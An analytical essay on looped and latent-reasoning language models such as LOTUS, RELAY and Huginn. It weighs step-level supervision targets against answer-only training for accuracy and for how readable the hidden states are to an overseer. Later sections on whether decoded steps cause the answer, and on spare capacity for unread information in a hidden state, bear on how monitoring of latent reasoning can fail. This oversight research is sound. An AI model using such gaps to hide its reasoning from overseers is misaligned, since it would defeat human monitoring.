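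Answer-only training also fails beyond GPT-2. On Llama 1B, latent states trained with only an answer loss scored 33.8%, against 33.0% for direct answers and 60.2% for written reasoning. On ProntoQA, a test of logical deduction, the latent states added nothing to the 78.6% that the model reached by answering directly. However, the curriculum without step targets reached 97.4% on this task, well above the 80.8% for written reasoning.

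### RELAY and longer problems

RELAY is the clearest case of per-iteration targets improving a looped model. Yu and colleagues trained three small models from scratch: a loop with a target at every iteration, a plain loop with only an answer loss, and an ordinary transformer that writes out its steps. Each had three layers, four attention heads and hidden states of 256 numbers. Each learned arithmetic, edit distance and longest increasing subsequence together, from a million examples per task, with a marker at the start of each input identifying the task.

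All three models were nearly perfect on problems of the lengths they had trained on. Yu and colleagues then tested them on longer ones:

| Task | Lengths in training | Lengths in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Up to 15 operators | 15 to 25 |
| Edit distance | Strings of up to 30 symbols | 30 to 40 |
| Longest increasing subsequence | Lists of up to 100 numbers | 100 to 120 |

Both loops were much more accurate than the model that wrote out its steps, and the loop with step targets was notably more accurate than the plain one. Yu and colleagues show these accuracies only as curves, so the exact gain is hard to state. Some of the gap between the loops could also come from their different training settings. The plain loop had twice the learning rate, and it weighted edit distance problems ten times as heavily as arithmetic and subsequence problems five times as heavily, while the loop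 with step targets weighted all three equally.

Still, it makes sense that step targets help more here than in LOTUS. In each of RELAY's tasks, the model repeats one kind of operation each round: working out one more operator, filling in one more row of a table, or processing ten more numbers. The labels therefore train the looped layers to apply a rule that they can repeat more times on a longer problem. A GSM8K word problem has no such rule, since its first step may be a subtraction and its second a percentage, and the six latent blocks of LOTUS don't push the model to handle those steps the same way.

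RELAY's advantage over written reasoning arose largely because the ordinary transformer had not been trained on long solutions. After fine-tuning on the loop's solutions to longer problems, the transformer came close to the loop's accuracy and in some cases slightly exceeded it, so writing out the steps reduced its accuracy little or not at all.

Labels also help on questions that join two facts, such as finding the birthplace of a book's author. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a looped transformer with no intermediate labels for such questions. The model fell short of perfect accuracy on combinations outside the training distribution. Yao and colleagues had earlier reached nearly 100% on the same kind of data by training a model to write out the intermediate entity. Because their model wrote the entity as visible text, the comparison doesn't show whether a step target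 inside the loop would close the gap.

### How strong is the written baseline?

The comparison with written reasoning matters most to a laboratory, because it already has written reasoning. The 3.3-point gap in LOTUS is less certain than it appears. Fan and colleagues seem to have reused Wei and colleagues' figures for written chain of thought on the equation data, since the two sets of figures match to the last decimal on three models and four test sets. Neither paper gives a spread for these figures. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 1B to write out its steps, their best result was 60.2%, which is 1.8 points above the 58.4% that Wei and colleagues report for the same model and training set. This difference between two versions of the baseline is as large as the estimated accuracy loss from using per-iteration rather than post-loop targets.

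Fan and colleagues also trained on solutions written in full sentences, and here they reported a spread for both methods. Post-loop LOTUS scored 68.1 ± 0.8% and written chain of thought 68.4 ± 0.6%, effectively a tie. They didn't run per-iteration targets on this data.

On three other sets of math problems, whether LOTUS-aux beats written reasoning depends on the size of the model. The sets are GSM-Hard, which has larger numbers, and MultiArith and SVAMP, which have simpler word problems. Across the three, LOTUS-aux averaged 63.7% against 62.1% for written reasoning on the 3B model, but 56.1% against 58.8% on the 1B model. Step targets may not explain the 3B result, since CODI, which doesn't use them, also averaged 62.1% on that model.

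A larger problem is that the written baseline is modest. Wei and colleagues found that the 3B model wrote about 28 tokens per GSM8K problem, because it had learned to copy the training data's style of a few equations followed by the answer. Current reasoning models can write thousands of tokens, try several approaches and go back when one fails. A latent model with six blocks can match a chain of six short equations and still fall far behind on problems that need a long search. I read the 3.3 points as the accuracy lost by replacing a short, direct written solution with latent steps, and I expect the gap to grow as solutions get longer.

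All of these models also learned their latent steps through fine-tuning on labelled solutions, mostly to school mathematics problems. Looped models such as Ouro learn to use their iterations during pretraining, on ordinary text with no step labels, and the experiments above don't show what step targets would do at that stage. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to think some extra training signal could help. It constructs a looped model that writes one token for every L steps of reasoning and keeps the intermediate steps in its hidden state. Predicting the next token doesn't supervise those hidden steps, so they may be hard to learn from pretraining alone, especially when L is large.

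The same paper suggests supervising only selected boundary states. In a looped model, that could mean setting a target after every fourth iteration and none in between. The LOTUS comparison covers only the two extremes, a target at every iteration and a target after only the last. The difference between them is small, so an intermediate schedule might lose no accuracy.

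## What do step labels and a fixed iteration count rule out?

The LOTUS accuracy results come from school mathematics, where every training problem has a written solution and almost every solution fits into six steps. Step targets reduce accuracy little there, partly because the problems suit them. They reduce it more on tasks where people disagree on the steps, some problems need far more steps than others, or the fastest method works on many parts of the problem at once.

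### Where the labels come from

The original GSM8K training set has about 7,500 problems, and the augmented set used for the LOTUS results has roughly 51 examples for each. A developer can also make labels by sampling solutions from an existing model and keeping the ones with correct answers. Fan and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B to study alternative solutions, and collected 58,155 for 7,444 questions. The method takes little effort, but it needs answers that a program can check and problems that some model can already solve in writing.

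Even in school mathematics, a gold trace is one of several possible solutions. A GSM8K test problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The gold trace starts with the number of sprints, 3×3=9, and then multiplies by the distance, 9×60=540. LOTUS's first block decodes to the distance per day, 3×60=180, which is an equally good start. In training, the step loss would have penalised that state even though the step is correct. In another problem, Janet has 16 eggs, eats three and bakes with four. The gold trace does both subtractions in one step, 16−3−4=9, while LOTUS's readout takes two, 3+4=7 and 16−7=9. If each iteration has to match one step, that difference shifts every later step by one iteration. The gold trace for a third problem omits the last step, so it ends at 12 when the answer is 18.

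To find solutions that really differed, Fan and colleagues looked for pairs in which each solution had at least two intermediate numbers that the other lacked. They found 653 questions with such a pair. The number of questions with a second valid method is probably higher, because this requirement is strict and one solution in each pair had to come from the training data.

Outside mathematics, there may be no standard solution to copy. Someone deciding whether a character in a story acted wrongly has no obvious first step, and two careful people could explain the same verdict very differently. A looped model may also use more iterations on such questions. Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop iterating on a token once another pass barely changed its prediction. On average, it took 3.5 more iterations on moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. This suggests that the questions needing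 more computation aren't necessarily the ones with step labels available, although slow convergence doesn't prove that Huginn was doing more reasoning.

Geiping and colleagues also hope that latent reasoning will capture abilities that people struggle to put into words, such as spatial thinking and physical intuition. Their evidence is thin. They plotted Huginn's hidden states across iterations and found that many settled, while some kept circling and others drifted steadily in one direction. Circling appeared, for example, on the "3" in a word problem. They suggest that circling might help with arithmetic and that drifting might help the model count its iterations, but the plots don't establish either. If such patterns matter, a text label can't describe them directly.

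### Methods that no label describes

Labs now train reasoning models largely with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and lets the model find its own method. A model that reasons in visible tokens leaves a record of its steps, even when the method is new. A latent block produces no text, and the step loss has no target on problems without a gold trace.

A developer could keep the step loss on old, labelled problems while reinforcement learning runs on new ones. The hidden states would then probably still decode neatly on the old problems, but might not on the new ones. The developer could also label the new problems with solutions from a model that reasons in writing. That would pull the latent model towards the other model's methods and provide no labels for problems the other model can't solve. Dropping the step loss would leave the model free to use its own methods but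 make its steps much harder to decode, as happened with LOTUS.

A model trained only on final answers can learn steps that are close to human ones or quite far from them. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined small looped models trained this way. In one task, the model gets a starting entity and a list of relations to follow in order through a graph of facts. The first design loops once for each input token. After every iteration, the next entity on the route became decodable at a fixed position, so one-hop labels would have described its method perfectly. The second design, whose loop count is drawn at random during training, stored successive entities at successive positions. Its region of activity moved forward by about one or two positions per iteration, so a label for each iteration would have fitted it badly.

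Liang and colleagues also found that both designs could use regularities in a task to reach correct answers without representing every intermediate state. The two designs differ in more than their loop counts, so the comparison doesn't show that random counts caused the second method. The models also weren't trained with reinforcement learning. But training scored only the answer, which left the method as open as reinforcement learning does, and two fairly similar architectures learned different methods for one simple task.

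### Six blocks and six iterations

Fan and colleagues chose K = 6 because 99% of GSM8K solutions have at most six steps. When a solution is longer, LOTUS writes the remaining steps as ordinary tokens. If the test set has the same proportion of long solutions, this affects about 13 of its 1,319 questions. It doesn't make those 13 harder to oversee, because the extra steps are visible. But a harder problem with a 200-step solution would leave 194 steps to write as tokens, which would remove most of the speed advantage. Raising K to 200 at the current width would require 5,000 latent positions, and pairing each step with an iteration would require 200 iterations.

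The width of the blocks also depends on how the labels are written. For solutions in full sentences, Fan and colleagues doubled the width from 25 positions to 50 and trained a new model. Width is fairly easy to increase after training, though. A model trained with 25 positions per block scored 70.5% when they ran it with 50 and 70.0% with 25.

The loop count is harder to change. The table compares models trained with different loop counts to a single model trained with six loops, which Fan and colleagues ran at different counts. All are the 3B version with post-loop targets.

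| Iterations | GSM8K accuracy, trained at this count | GSM8K accuracy, trained at 6 and run at this count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 22.7% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 23.2% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 68.1% | 68.7% |
| 6 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 7 | – | 69.3% |

In the second row, a model trained for two iterations scored only 14.6%, while the six-iteration model scored 40.0% when it stopped after two. The same Llama model scored 38.3% with no latent reasoning, so training with so few iterations made it worse. The curriculum is probably why, since a model that ends with two iterations and six blocks has to absorb three steps for each iteration it gains, instead of the usual one. The left-hand column therefore shows that the iteration count has to suit the curriculum, but it is weaker evidence of how many iterations the mathematics requires.

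The last row matters more to someone running the finished model. A seventh iteration lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, less than the variation between training runs, so an operator gains nothing by looping longer on a hard problem. Easy problems don't take less computation either, since LOTUS runs six iterations even when the solution has two steps.

Per-iteration targets would probably make the iteration count more rigid. In LOTUS-aux, block 5 has its target at iteration 5, so a run that stops after three iterations ends before blocks 4 to 6 reach the iterations at which training scored them. A seventh iteration has no label. RELAY (Yu et al.) avoids a fixed count only because its tasks have a rule that gives the number of steps in advance.

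Huginn was trained without step labels, using random loop counts that mostly fell below the mean of 32 but were occasionally far above it. The loss applied only to the next-token prediction after the last iteration, so training rewarded useful output wherever the loop stopped, and the finished model can run well past its usual training count. A post-loop target could in principle work the same way, because each block has the same target whenever the loop ends. Random counts are harder to combine with one step per iteration, because a short run would skip the later steps.

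This flexibility has been more useful for saving computation than for adding it. In the tests described earlier, Huginn's GSM8K accuracy rose by only 0.6 points between 32 and 64 iterations. When Geiping and colleagues let the model stop early on easy tokens, its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56.

Unlabelled loops also fail if they run too far beyond their training. Both designs that Liang and colleagues studied handled problems somewhat longer than those they had trained on, but became unreliable beyond that because small errors in the hidden states persisted and built up. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in a simplified model that decides which points in a graph are connected. They trained it with three iterations on chains of four points. With six iterations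 it solved chains of 16 points exactly, but it missed real connections with too few iterations and reported false ones with too many. A laboratory that gives up a free loop count for legibility therefore loses only a limited range of useful loop counts.

### One hop at a time, or double the distance

The connectivity problem also shows how labels can slow a loop down. In one example, the model has to decide whether A connects to I, given the eight links of a chain from A to I in random order. The obvious labels extend the route by one link per iteration, from "A reaches B" to "A reaches C" and so on up to "A reaches I", which takes eight iterations.

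A looped model can instead join short routes into longer ones at every position simultaneously. If A reaches C and C reaches E, then A reaches E. Labels for this method would be:

| Iteration | Routes joined | Links per route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–C, C–E, E–G, G–I | 2 |
| 2 | A–E, E–I | 4 |
| 3 | A–I | 8 |

One-hop labels cover t links after t iterations, and doubling labels cover 2^t. The 1,024-link path mentioned earlier therefore needs 1,024 iterations with one-hop labels and 10 with doubling labels, because 2^10 = 1,024.

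Several proofs show that a transformer can work this way. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), a looped model with extra blank positions doubles the distance it covers with each iteration, so the number of iterations grows with the logarithm of the number of points. Zhu and colleagues' looped model needs 1 + ⌈log₂ D⌉ iterations, where D is the number of links in the shortest route between the two points farthest apart. For D = 1,024, that is 11 iterations. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer with d ordinary layers can handle any graph of up to 2^((d−20)/2) points. Forty layers are enough for 1,024 points, and every two further layers double that limit.

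Doubling is also close to the best possible. According to *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log D unless the model becomes very wide. That result assumes an unproved conjecture about how fast parallel computers can distinguish one long cycle from two cycles half its length.

The saving is in waiting time, and the total work can increase, as Zhu and colleagues note about their own theorem. A model that doesn't know which links matter has to track routes between all pairs of points, which is about a million pairs for 1,025 points. A simple method that tries every possible midpoint makes about a billion checks per iteration, while following the path one link at a time takes 1,024 lookups. The model also needs space to store all this, and the proof in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* uses a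 number of blank positions that grows with the cube of the input size.

An overseer could still read the doubling labels. If they list only the routes on the path, the 1,024-link example has 512 statements at the first iteration and 256 at the second, halving down to one at the tenth, for a total of 1,023. One-hop labels contain 1,024 statements, so the amount of text is nearly the same, and a reader can check each join in either version. However, the doubling version needs much wider blocks, because the first iteration has to hold 512 statements at once.

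So the slowdown comes from using one-hop labels, and step labels don't have to be one-hop. One-hop labels are the natural choice for a developer who takes labels from written solutions, since people and chain-of-thought models write one step at a time.

How much a laboratory would lose in practice depends on whether training without labels finds the faster method, and so far the evidence that it does is weak. The model that Yang and colleagues trained on final answers triples its reach on every iteration, so it could cover 1,024 links in seven iterations, and one-hop labels would prevent that. But the tripling is built into their simplified attention block, which multiplies the graph information by itself twice per pass. Training only adjusts how strongly that information carries forward. Neither of the designs that Liang and colleagues studied learned to double its reach, although their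 relation-following task allows it in principle, since a model could combine neighbouring relations first and apply the result to the starting entity later. One-hop labels would slow models like these only a little, and doubling labels might teach them a faster method than they found on their own.

### Which problems suit a loop

In *To CoT or To Loop?*, Xu and Sato (2025) describe a calculation as a graph in which each node is one small operation and each arrow carries a result to the operation that uses it. The graph's size is its number of nodes, and its depth is the number of arrows on its longest path. They prove that chain of thought can carry out the calculation in a number of steps proportional to the graph's size, while a looped transformer can do it in a number of iterations proportional to the graph's depth.

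A chain of thought gets longer as it runs, so it has room for every intermediate result. A loop keeps rewriting the same positions, so Xu and Sato have to assume that the results needed at any one time fit into memory proportional to the input length. Blank positions like those in LOTUS are one way to add room.

A problem from the GSM8K training set shows the difference on a small scale. A bus driver works two hours a day, at 12 kilometres an hour for three days and 9 kilometres an hour for two. The gold trace has five steps, but only three have to happen in sequence:

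| Iteration | In written order | As early as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×2=6 | 3×2=6 and 2×2=4 |
| 2 | 6×12=72 | 6×12=72 and 4×9=36 |
| 3 | 2×2=4 | 72+36=108 |
| 4 | 4×9=36 | – |
| 5 | 72+36=108 | – |

LOTUS-aux follows the written order, so it places the second multiplication for the number of hours at iteration 3, though nothing prevents the model from doing it at iteration 1. This loses two iterations out of five. Nearly every GSM8K problem has at most six steps, so a large penalty for labels in written order can't show up there. For arithmetic, a short program could sort the steps into the right-hand column by checking which results each equation uses. Sorting prose would be harder, because a sentence often doesn't show which earlier sentences it depends on.

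In some standard problems, depth is much smaller than size. Xu and Sato name three that a loop can solve in about (log n)² iterations for an input of length n: solving linear equations, checking whether a string fits a fixed grammar, and deciding whether two groups can be paired off completely when only certain pairs are allowed. If a widely held assumption about circuits is right, a chain of thought can't solve them in the same number of steps, though a longer one can. One label per operation would make the loop's iteration count grow with size too, so the loop would lose its advantage on these problems. When every operation needs the previous result, depth grows along with size, and the same labels hardly slow the loop.

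Xu and Sato show that chain of thought, when it chooses tokens at random, can estimate how many solutions some problems have in cases where a looped model without randomness can't do so in reasonable time. The estimate can reach any chosen accuracy with high probability. This result also depends on an unproved assumption, that randomness helps with some counting problems. For example, a loop is well suited to deciding whether a complete pairing exists. To estimate the number of complete pairings, however, researchers know a fast randomised method but no comparable one without randomness. Better step labels wouldn't help a loop with this, because they wouldn't let it make random choices.

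Like the earlier proof about simulating chain of thought, these results show only that suitable weights exist.

### Targets at only some iterations

A developer could keep some legibility and give the loop more freedom by labelling only the boundary states proposed in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*. The proposal is a conjecture and has not been tested experimentally, but the resulting record could resemble the output of the paper's looped model, which simulates a simple computer and outputs only every L-th state.

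The model could use any method between two boundaries. With labels at 32 links and at 1,024, for example, it could double the number of links covered at each iteration, reaching the first boundary in five iterations and the second in five more. The developer would also need fewer labels, and could place them where different solutions agree. The bus problem has a second valid solution, which works out the distance for each day (24 and 18 kilometres) before adding the days up. Both solutions pass through 72, 36 and 108. Training on only those three numbers would allow either method, whereas training on the full gold trace penalises one of them.

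The overseer loses the ability to check each step. An error in any of the L steps before a boundary state could make it wrong, and even when the state is right, the overseer doesn't know how the model got there. In the simulated computer, the rule for each step is known, so anyone can easily recompute the missing states from the last visible one. A language model working on a word problem or a legal question has no published rule for its next step. The overseer would have to solve that part of the problem independently, and could then confirm only that the two results match.

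Some problems have no useful boundary. The two solutions to the sprint problem, one that first calculates 9 sprints a week and one that first calculates 180 metres a day, share only the answer, 540. If a target allowed both, the overseer would learn from it only the answer the model was about to output.

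## How much reasoning can be read from the supervised states?

When Fan and colleagues decoded LOTUS's hidden states on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, the tokens matched the gold trace position by position 70.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for a version trained without step targets. Step targets clearly make the states more readable, but single-token accuracy doesn't measure how often a reader can recover a whole step. These figures also come from post-loop targets, and the evidence on per-iteration targets is thinner.

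### How a readout is scored

To read LOTUS, Fan and colleagues run the loop to the end and apply the model's output layer to the final hidden state at each of the 150 latent positions. This gives a probability for each of about 128,000 tokens at every position. Joining the most probable token from each position in a block produces a line of text.

Two measures compare each position with its gold token. The first is whether the gold token ranks first or in the top five. The second is the gold token's negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the same quantity as the cross-entropy in the training losses, so lower is better.

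Both measures require the token to be in exactly the right position. In the problem about Janet's eggs, the second gold step multiplies the nine remaining eggs by their price of $2 each. The table lines up the gold trace with LOTUS's readout, with each number or symbol as one token and without the brackets around each equation.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
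| Block 1, gold | 16 | − | 3 | − | 4 | = | 9 |
| Block 1, readout | 3 | + | 4 | = | 7 | end mark | filler |
| Block 2, gold | 9 | × | 2 | = | 18 | | |
| Block 2, readout | 16 | − | 7 | = | 9 | | |

Only one of the 12 gold tokens matches, the equals sign in block 2, but the readout is still a valid solution. Block 3, which has no gold step to match, decodes to "9×2=18", and the model correctly answers 18. The score therefore measures agreement with one particular solution and can be very low even when the readout is valid.

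The readout also contains a lot of junk. Positions beyond the end of a step have no target and fill up with repeated numbers and end marks. In the same problem, block 4 decodes to the false equation "18×2=18". In another problem, about a download that restarts partway through, blocks 4 and 5 both decode to "140+20=120", and LOTUS answers 180 instead of the correct 160. A false equation can therefore accompany a wrong answer or be left over in a block that contains no real step. The overseer doesn't know in advance how many blocks contain real steps.

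### Why the readout depends on both losses

Fan and colleagues repeated the measurement on models trained with only one of LOTUS's two losses.

| Training | Gold token first | Gold token in top five | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step loss and answer loss | 70.9% | 85.8% | 3.07 |
| Answer loss only | 9.4% | 26.5% | 5.97 |
| Step loss only | 9.1% | 17.1% | 9.29 |

With only the answer loss, training never assigns the first step to block 1 or a particular digit to that block's third position. The model can store intermediate results anywhere, in any form that helps it reach the answer. A score of 9.4% therefore shows that the results rarely appear where the gold trace would put them, but they may still be present elsewhere or in another form.

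The step-only result is more surprising because the step loss trains the same predictions that the score measures. Fan and colleagues attribute it to the absence of an answer loss, which would favour combinations of tokens that make sense together.

That may be right, but two details of the training could also have lowered the step-only score. Fan and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to keep based on answer accuracy, which is a poor guide for a model trained without an answer loss, and they don't mention making an exception for the step-only model. The answer loss may also cover the written steps that remain during the curriculum. If so, removing it would remove the part of the curriculum that Chen and colleagues found essential. The result shows that this recipe needs both losses, but it's weaker evidence that the step loss can't produce readable states by itself.

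### What per-iteration targets give

Fan and colleagues report readout scores for LOTUS-aux, where a separate decoder reads block t after iteration t, but none for per-iteration targets that use the main output layer.

| Readout of LOTUS-aux | Gold token first | Gold token in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder continues from the tokens it has written | 64.5% | 76.7% |
| Decoder receives the correct earlier tokens | 84.3% | 93.9% |
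| Final states, through the decoder's output layer alone | 12.4% | 25.8% |

The first row matches an overseer's situation, because a new problem has no gold trace to feed the decoder. The 64.5% is 6.4 points below post-loop LOTUS, but this gap doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule, because the two models also use different decoders. When a decoder writes freely, an early departure from the gold trace also affects the tokens that follow.

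The decoder's text is much cleaner than LOTUS's readout. For Janet's eggs it produced "3+4=7", "16−7=9" and "9×2=18" before repeating itself. However, the decoder is a full-size language model that can do arithmetic, so once it has generated "16−7=", it can compute the 9 without reading it from the hidden state. The 84.3% in the second row is even harder to interpret, because there the decoder receives the correct start of each equation. LOTUS's readout is better evidence of what the states contain, because the output layer decodes each position separately and can't use one decoded token to work out the next.

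The last row shows that the states used for the answer, those after six iterations, decode poorly through the decoder's output layer. This test is harsh because it skips the rest of the decoder. Some of the right numbers still appear among the filler. A fairer test would run the whole decoder on the final version of each block, but Fan and colleagues don't include this readout.

RELAY provides the best evidence that per-iteration targets can produce readable states without a large decoder. Yu and colleagues tested it on finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of 105 numbers, slightly longer than any list in training. The solution takes 11 iterations, each of which outputs ten numbers and a separator. They measured the accuracy of each of the 121 tokens, and most were close to 100%. Results were similar for a list of 101 numbers. On all three of RELAY's tasks, token accuracy stayed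 above 90% even for the longest test problems.

RELAY's tasks are much easier to score well on than word problems, which can have several valid solutions and steps of different lengths. In RELAY's tasks, a fixed procedure determines every number in the table, so the model can't lose marks for choosing another valid solution, and every row has the same length.

Yu and colleagues made the same measurement on an ordinary transformer that writes out its steps. Its early tokens were accurate and its later ones were increasingly wrong, except the separators, which stayed accurate throughout. The model had learned the layout of a solution but could not continue the calculation.

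Predictable layout tokens could also raise LOTUS's score. For example, if "9×2=18" takes seven tokens, including an opening and a closing bracket, three of them are largely predictable because the brackets and the equals sign appear in nearly every step. If LOTUS always got those three right, an overall rate of 70.9% would mean only 49% of the numbers and operators were right. The true figure is probably higher, because the positions of the layout tokens change with the length of the equation, which makes them harder to predict. Fan and colleagues don't report accuracy for numbers and layout separately.

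### From single tokens to whole steps

An overseer needs whole steps, since one wrong digit makes an equation false. If each token in a ten-token step had an independent 70.9% chance of being right, the chance of getting the whole step right would be

0.709¹⁰ ≈ 0.032

or about 3%. Even RELAY's accuracy would leave errors in long solutions. At 99% per token, an 11-token row would be fully correct 90% of the time, but all 121 tokens would be correct only 30% of the time.

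LOTUS's errors aren't independent, though. The loop computes all positions together, and neighbouring tokens tend to belong to the same equation. When the model starts with "3+4=7" instead of "16−3−4=9", nearly every token in the block is wrong at once. An extra step also moves the later steps into different blocks, which causes more errors together. Some problems are also easier than others, so correct steps cluster in the same solutions.

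A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose LOTUS follows the gold step 60% of the time and then gets each token right with 98% probability. The other 40% of the time it produces something else, which matches 30% of the tokens by coincidence. The average is still about 71% per token:

0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.71

If 60% of steps have 98% token accuracy and the rest are almost never fully correct, about 49% of ten-token steps are fully correct, since 0.6 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.49. These proportions are invented, and the real rate could be higher or lower. For steps of equal length, it can't exceed the overall token accuracy of 70.9%, and it would reach that only if every step were either entirely right or entirely wrong.

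The log-likelihood somewhat supports clustering. If LOTUS's 3.07 is an average per token, like the step loss, it is high for a model that is right 71% of the time. If the correct positions average 0.3, the wrong ones must average nearly 10, which corresponds to a probability below 1 in 10,000 for the gold token. So LOTUS often assigns almost no probability to the gold token, as one would expect when it is predicting a different equation.

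The top-five figure of 85.8% is of limited help to an overseer. The gold token is usually among the five candidates, but someone without the gold trace has to choose among them at every position. A ten-token step has 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, possible combinations.

The missing measurement is the share of blocks that decode to a complete, true and relevant equation, whether or not it matches the gold trace. A program could check the arithmetic, and a person or another model could check a sample for relevance.

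### Valid steps that the gold trace lacks

Fan and colleagues tested whether the states contain parts of other valid solutions. They used 341 training questions that had both a gold trace and a correct alternative that never appeared in training. For each question, they collected the intermediate numbers found only in the alternative and searched for them at all 150 latent positions. As a control, they searched for random numbers taken from other questions.

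In LOTUS, 15.3% of the alternative numbers ranked first at some position, and 64.0% reached the top five. For LOTUS-aux with its decoder generating freely, the figures were 5.6% and 39.2%.

| Numbers in LOTUS's readout | NLL at best position | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the gold trace | 0.07 | 93% |
| Only in the alternative | 4.28 | 1.4% |
| Random | 8.16 | 0.03% |

The alternative numbers are therefore about 50 times as probable as the random ones, so the states contain more than a memorised copy of the gold trace. But the test counts numbers rather than steps, and a number needs to appear only once, anywhere, to count. Fan and colleagues don't report how often the random numbers reached the top five, so the 64.0% has no direct baseline.

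The control is also fairly easy to beat, because a random number from another question is usually unrelated to the question being tested, while an alternative step combines quantities that the question mentions. The model might give some probability to many such combinations, including useless ones. A better control would use the results of plausible but wrong steps, such as adding two speeds that the solution never adds.

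The bus driver problem shows why a number on its own may not be a readable step. Both daily distances from the alternative solution appear in the readout, 24 with a probability of 77% and 18 with 14%. But the 24 is at position 142, in the sixth block, and the gold trace has only five steps. The 18 is at position 116, in the fifth block but well past the end of that block's equation. Neither position had a target for this problem. Someone reading from left to right would find the start of the alternative solution after the end of the gold one.

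### What is readable without targets

Looped models can be partly readable without any step labels. In Lu and colleagues' tests of Huginn, almost all of the top five tokens were numbers when decoded with the right method, but they showed no clear sequence of steps. The final answer initially ranked above the intermediate result, though for most problems the order reversed around the sixth iteration. Lu and colleagues suggest that Huginn might be revising its answer based on the intermediate result, and leave this question for later work.

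*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses the same kind of readout to find when an intermediate value becomes decodable. The timing matters because a correct value can appear for different reasons. A value that emerges gradually is consistent with step-by-step computation, while one that emerges unusually early suggests a shortcut.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a more encouraging account of Huginn on questions with several candidate answers. It decodes the state through the closing layers after each of 30 iterations. Huginn was trained with random loop counts, so each readout is the prediction the model would output if it stopped there. Probability first spread over several candidates and then concentrated on one. In 32% of cases the model later switched to another candidate, usually abandoning the wrong answer closest in meaning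 to the question. Making the task easier shortened the early phase of spread-out probability by 54%, which suggests the readout tracks something real about the computation.

An overseer can read Ouro's provisional answers in a similar way, by comparing them across the four iterations to see whether the answer changed. In both models, the overseer can see the current leading answer, but recovering the calculation behind it would require a different readout.

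Some intermediate results also become readable without text targets. In *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a method called PMPS to train models that produce latent tokens one after another. PMPS compares the latent tokens and the written gold trace with a shared set of learned reference vectors, called prototypes, and trains the two to match the prototypes in similar ways. One latent token can correspond to several written tokens or share one with its neighbours, so the method doesn't require splitting the trace into steps.

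In one test problem, a woman pays $500 for materials and $800 for a jeweller, then 10% of that total for insurance. Li and colleagues decoded GPT-2's six latent tokens through its output layer. The second decoded to 1300 and the fourth to 130, which are the two intermediate results. Other positions decoded to arithmetic symbols, and the model correctly answered 1430. When the same model was trained with SIM-CoT, which does have step targets, the third latent token decoded to 130 and each of the last three to 1300, and the model incorrectly answered 1330.

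This is one of a few selected examples, and Li and colleagues give no overall readout score, so it doesn't show that PMPS is more readable than SIM-CoT. They did find a broader weakness in SIM-CoT over 100 test problems, where its last three latent tokens were much more alike than its first three, with an average cosine similarity of 0.805 against 0.591 (identical directions score 1). They attribute this to missing targets, since nearly all the training problems have fewer than six steps. LOTUS's unused blocks similarly fill with repeats.

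Compared with PMPS, LOTUS's targets add the rest of the equation and a known place to look for it. Numbers such as 1300 and 130 help someone who already knows how to solve the problem, but they don't show which operation connected them. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes a search that can recover some of that structure by working backwards from the answer through the latent positions, but it needs a gold trace or another valid solution to look for, which an overseer usually won't have for a new problem.

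## Did the step that can be read produce the answer?

A step target controls what a hidden state decodes to, but not which parts of that state the later iterations use, so a model could hold "2×3=6" in readable form and still compute its answer another way. Fan and colleagues point out that in LOTUS the answer always comes from the hidden states. The decoded tokens are used in the training loss, but the model never feeds them back into its computation.

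No published study appears to have tested whether the readable steps in a looped model with step targets cause its answers. Experiments on related models suggest that step labels can make a model depend more on its latent states, at least in arithmetic, but they don't show that the model depends on the part of those states a person can read.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a small example of the difference between information that can be read from a model and information the model uses. It studied transformers that predict closing brackets. A probe, a simple model fitted to the trained transformers' hidden states, could estimate how deeply the brackets were nested, with a correlation of 0.67. Yet deleting the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder test sets. The transformers did need to attend to the most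 recent bracket still open.

### How much a state could hold besides its token

LOTUS's readout picks one token out of about 128,000 at each position, and naming one of them takes

log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits

The hidden state behind it, in the 3B model, is a vector of 3,072 numbers. Stored at 16 bits each, they have a nominal capacity of

3,072 × 16 = 49,152 bits

or nearly 2,900 times as much. The step loss asks only for a high probability on the right token, and a vast number of different states satisfy that. Two states could both decode to "6" while only one of them also held the final answer.

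These figures are upper limits on what a state could store and don't show that it stores anything extra. The usable capacity is much smaller than 49,152 bits because most possible bit patterns never occur in a working model, the numbers in a vector are correlated, and later layers may treat two slightly different vectors as the same. Still, a second intermediate result would need only a little of that usable capacity.

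There is some direct evidence that latent states hold more than a single written step would. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a modified Coconut on GPT-2 that could do its first step in latent form and write out the rest. They sampled 100 continuations for each GSM8K problem and counted the different next steps, which averaged 18.75 after a latent first step and 3.68 after a written one. At least one of the 100 solutions was correct for 82% of problems with a latent first step, compared with 62% with a written one.

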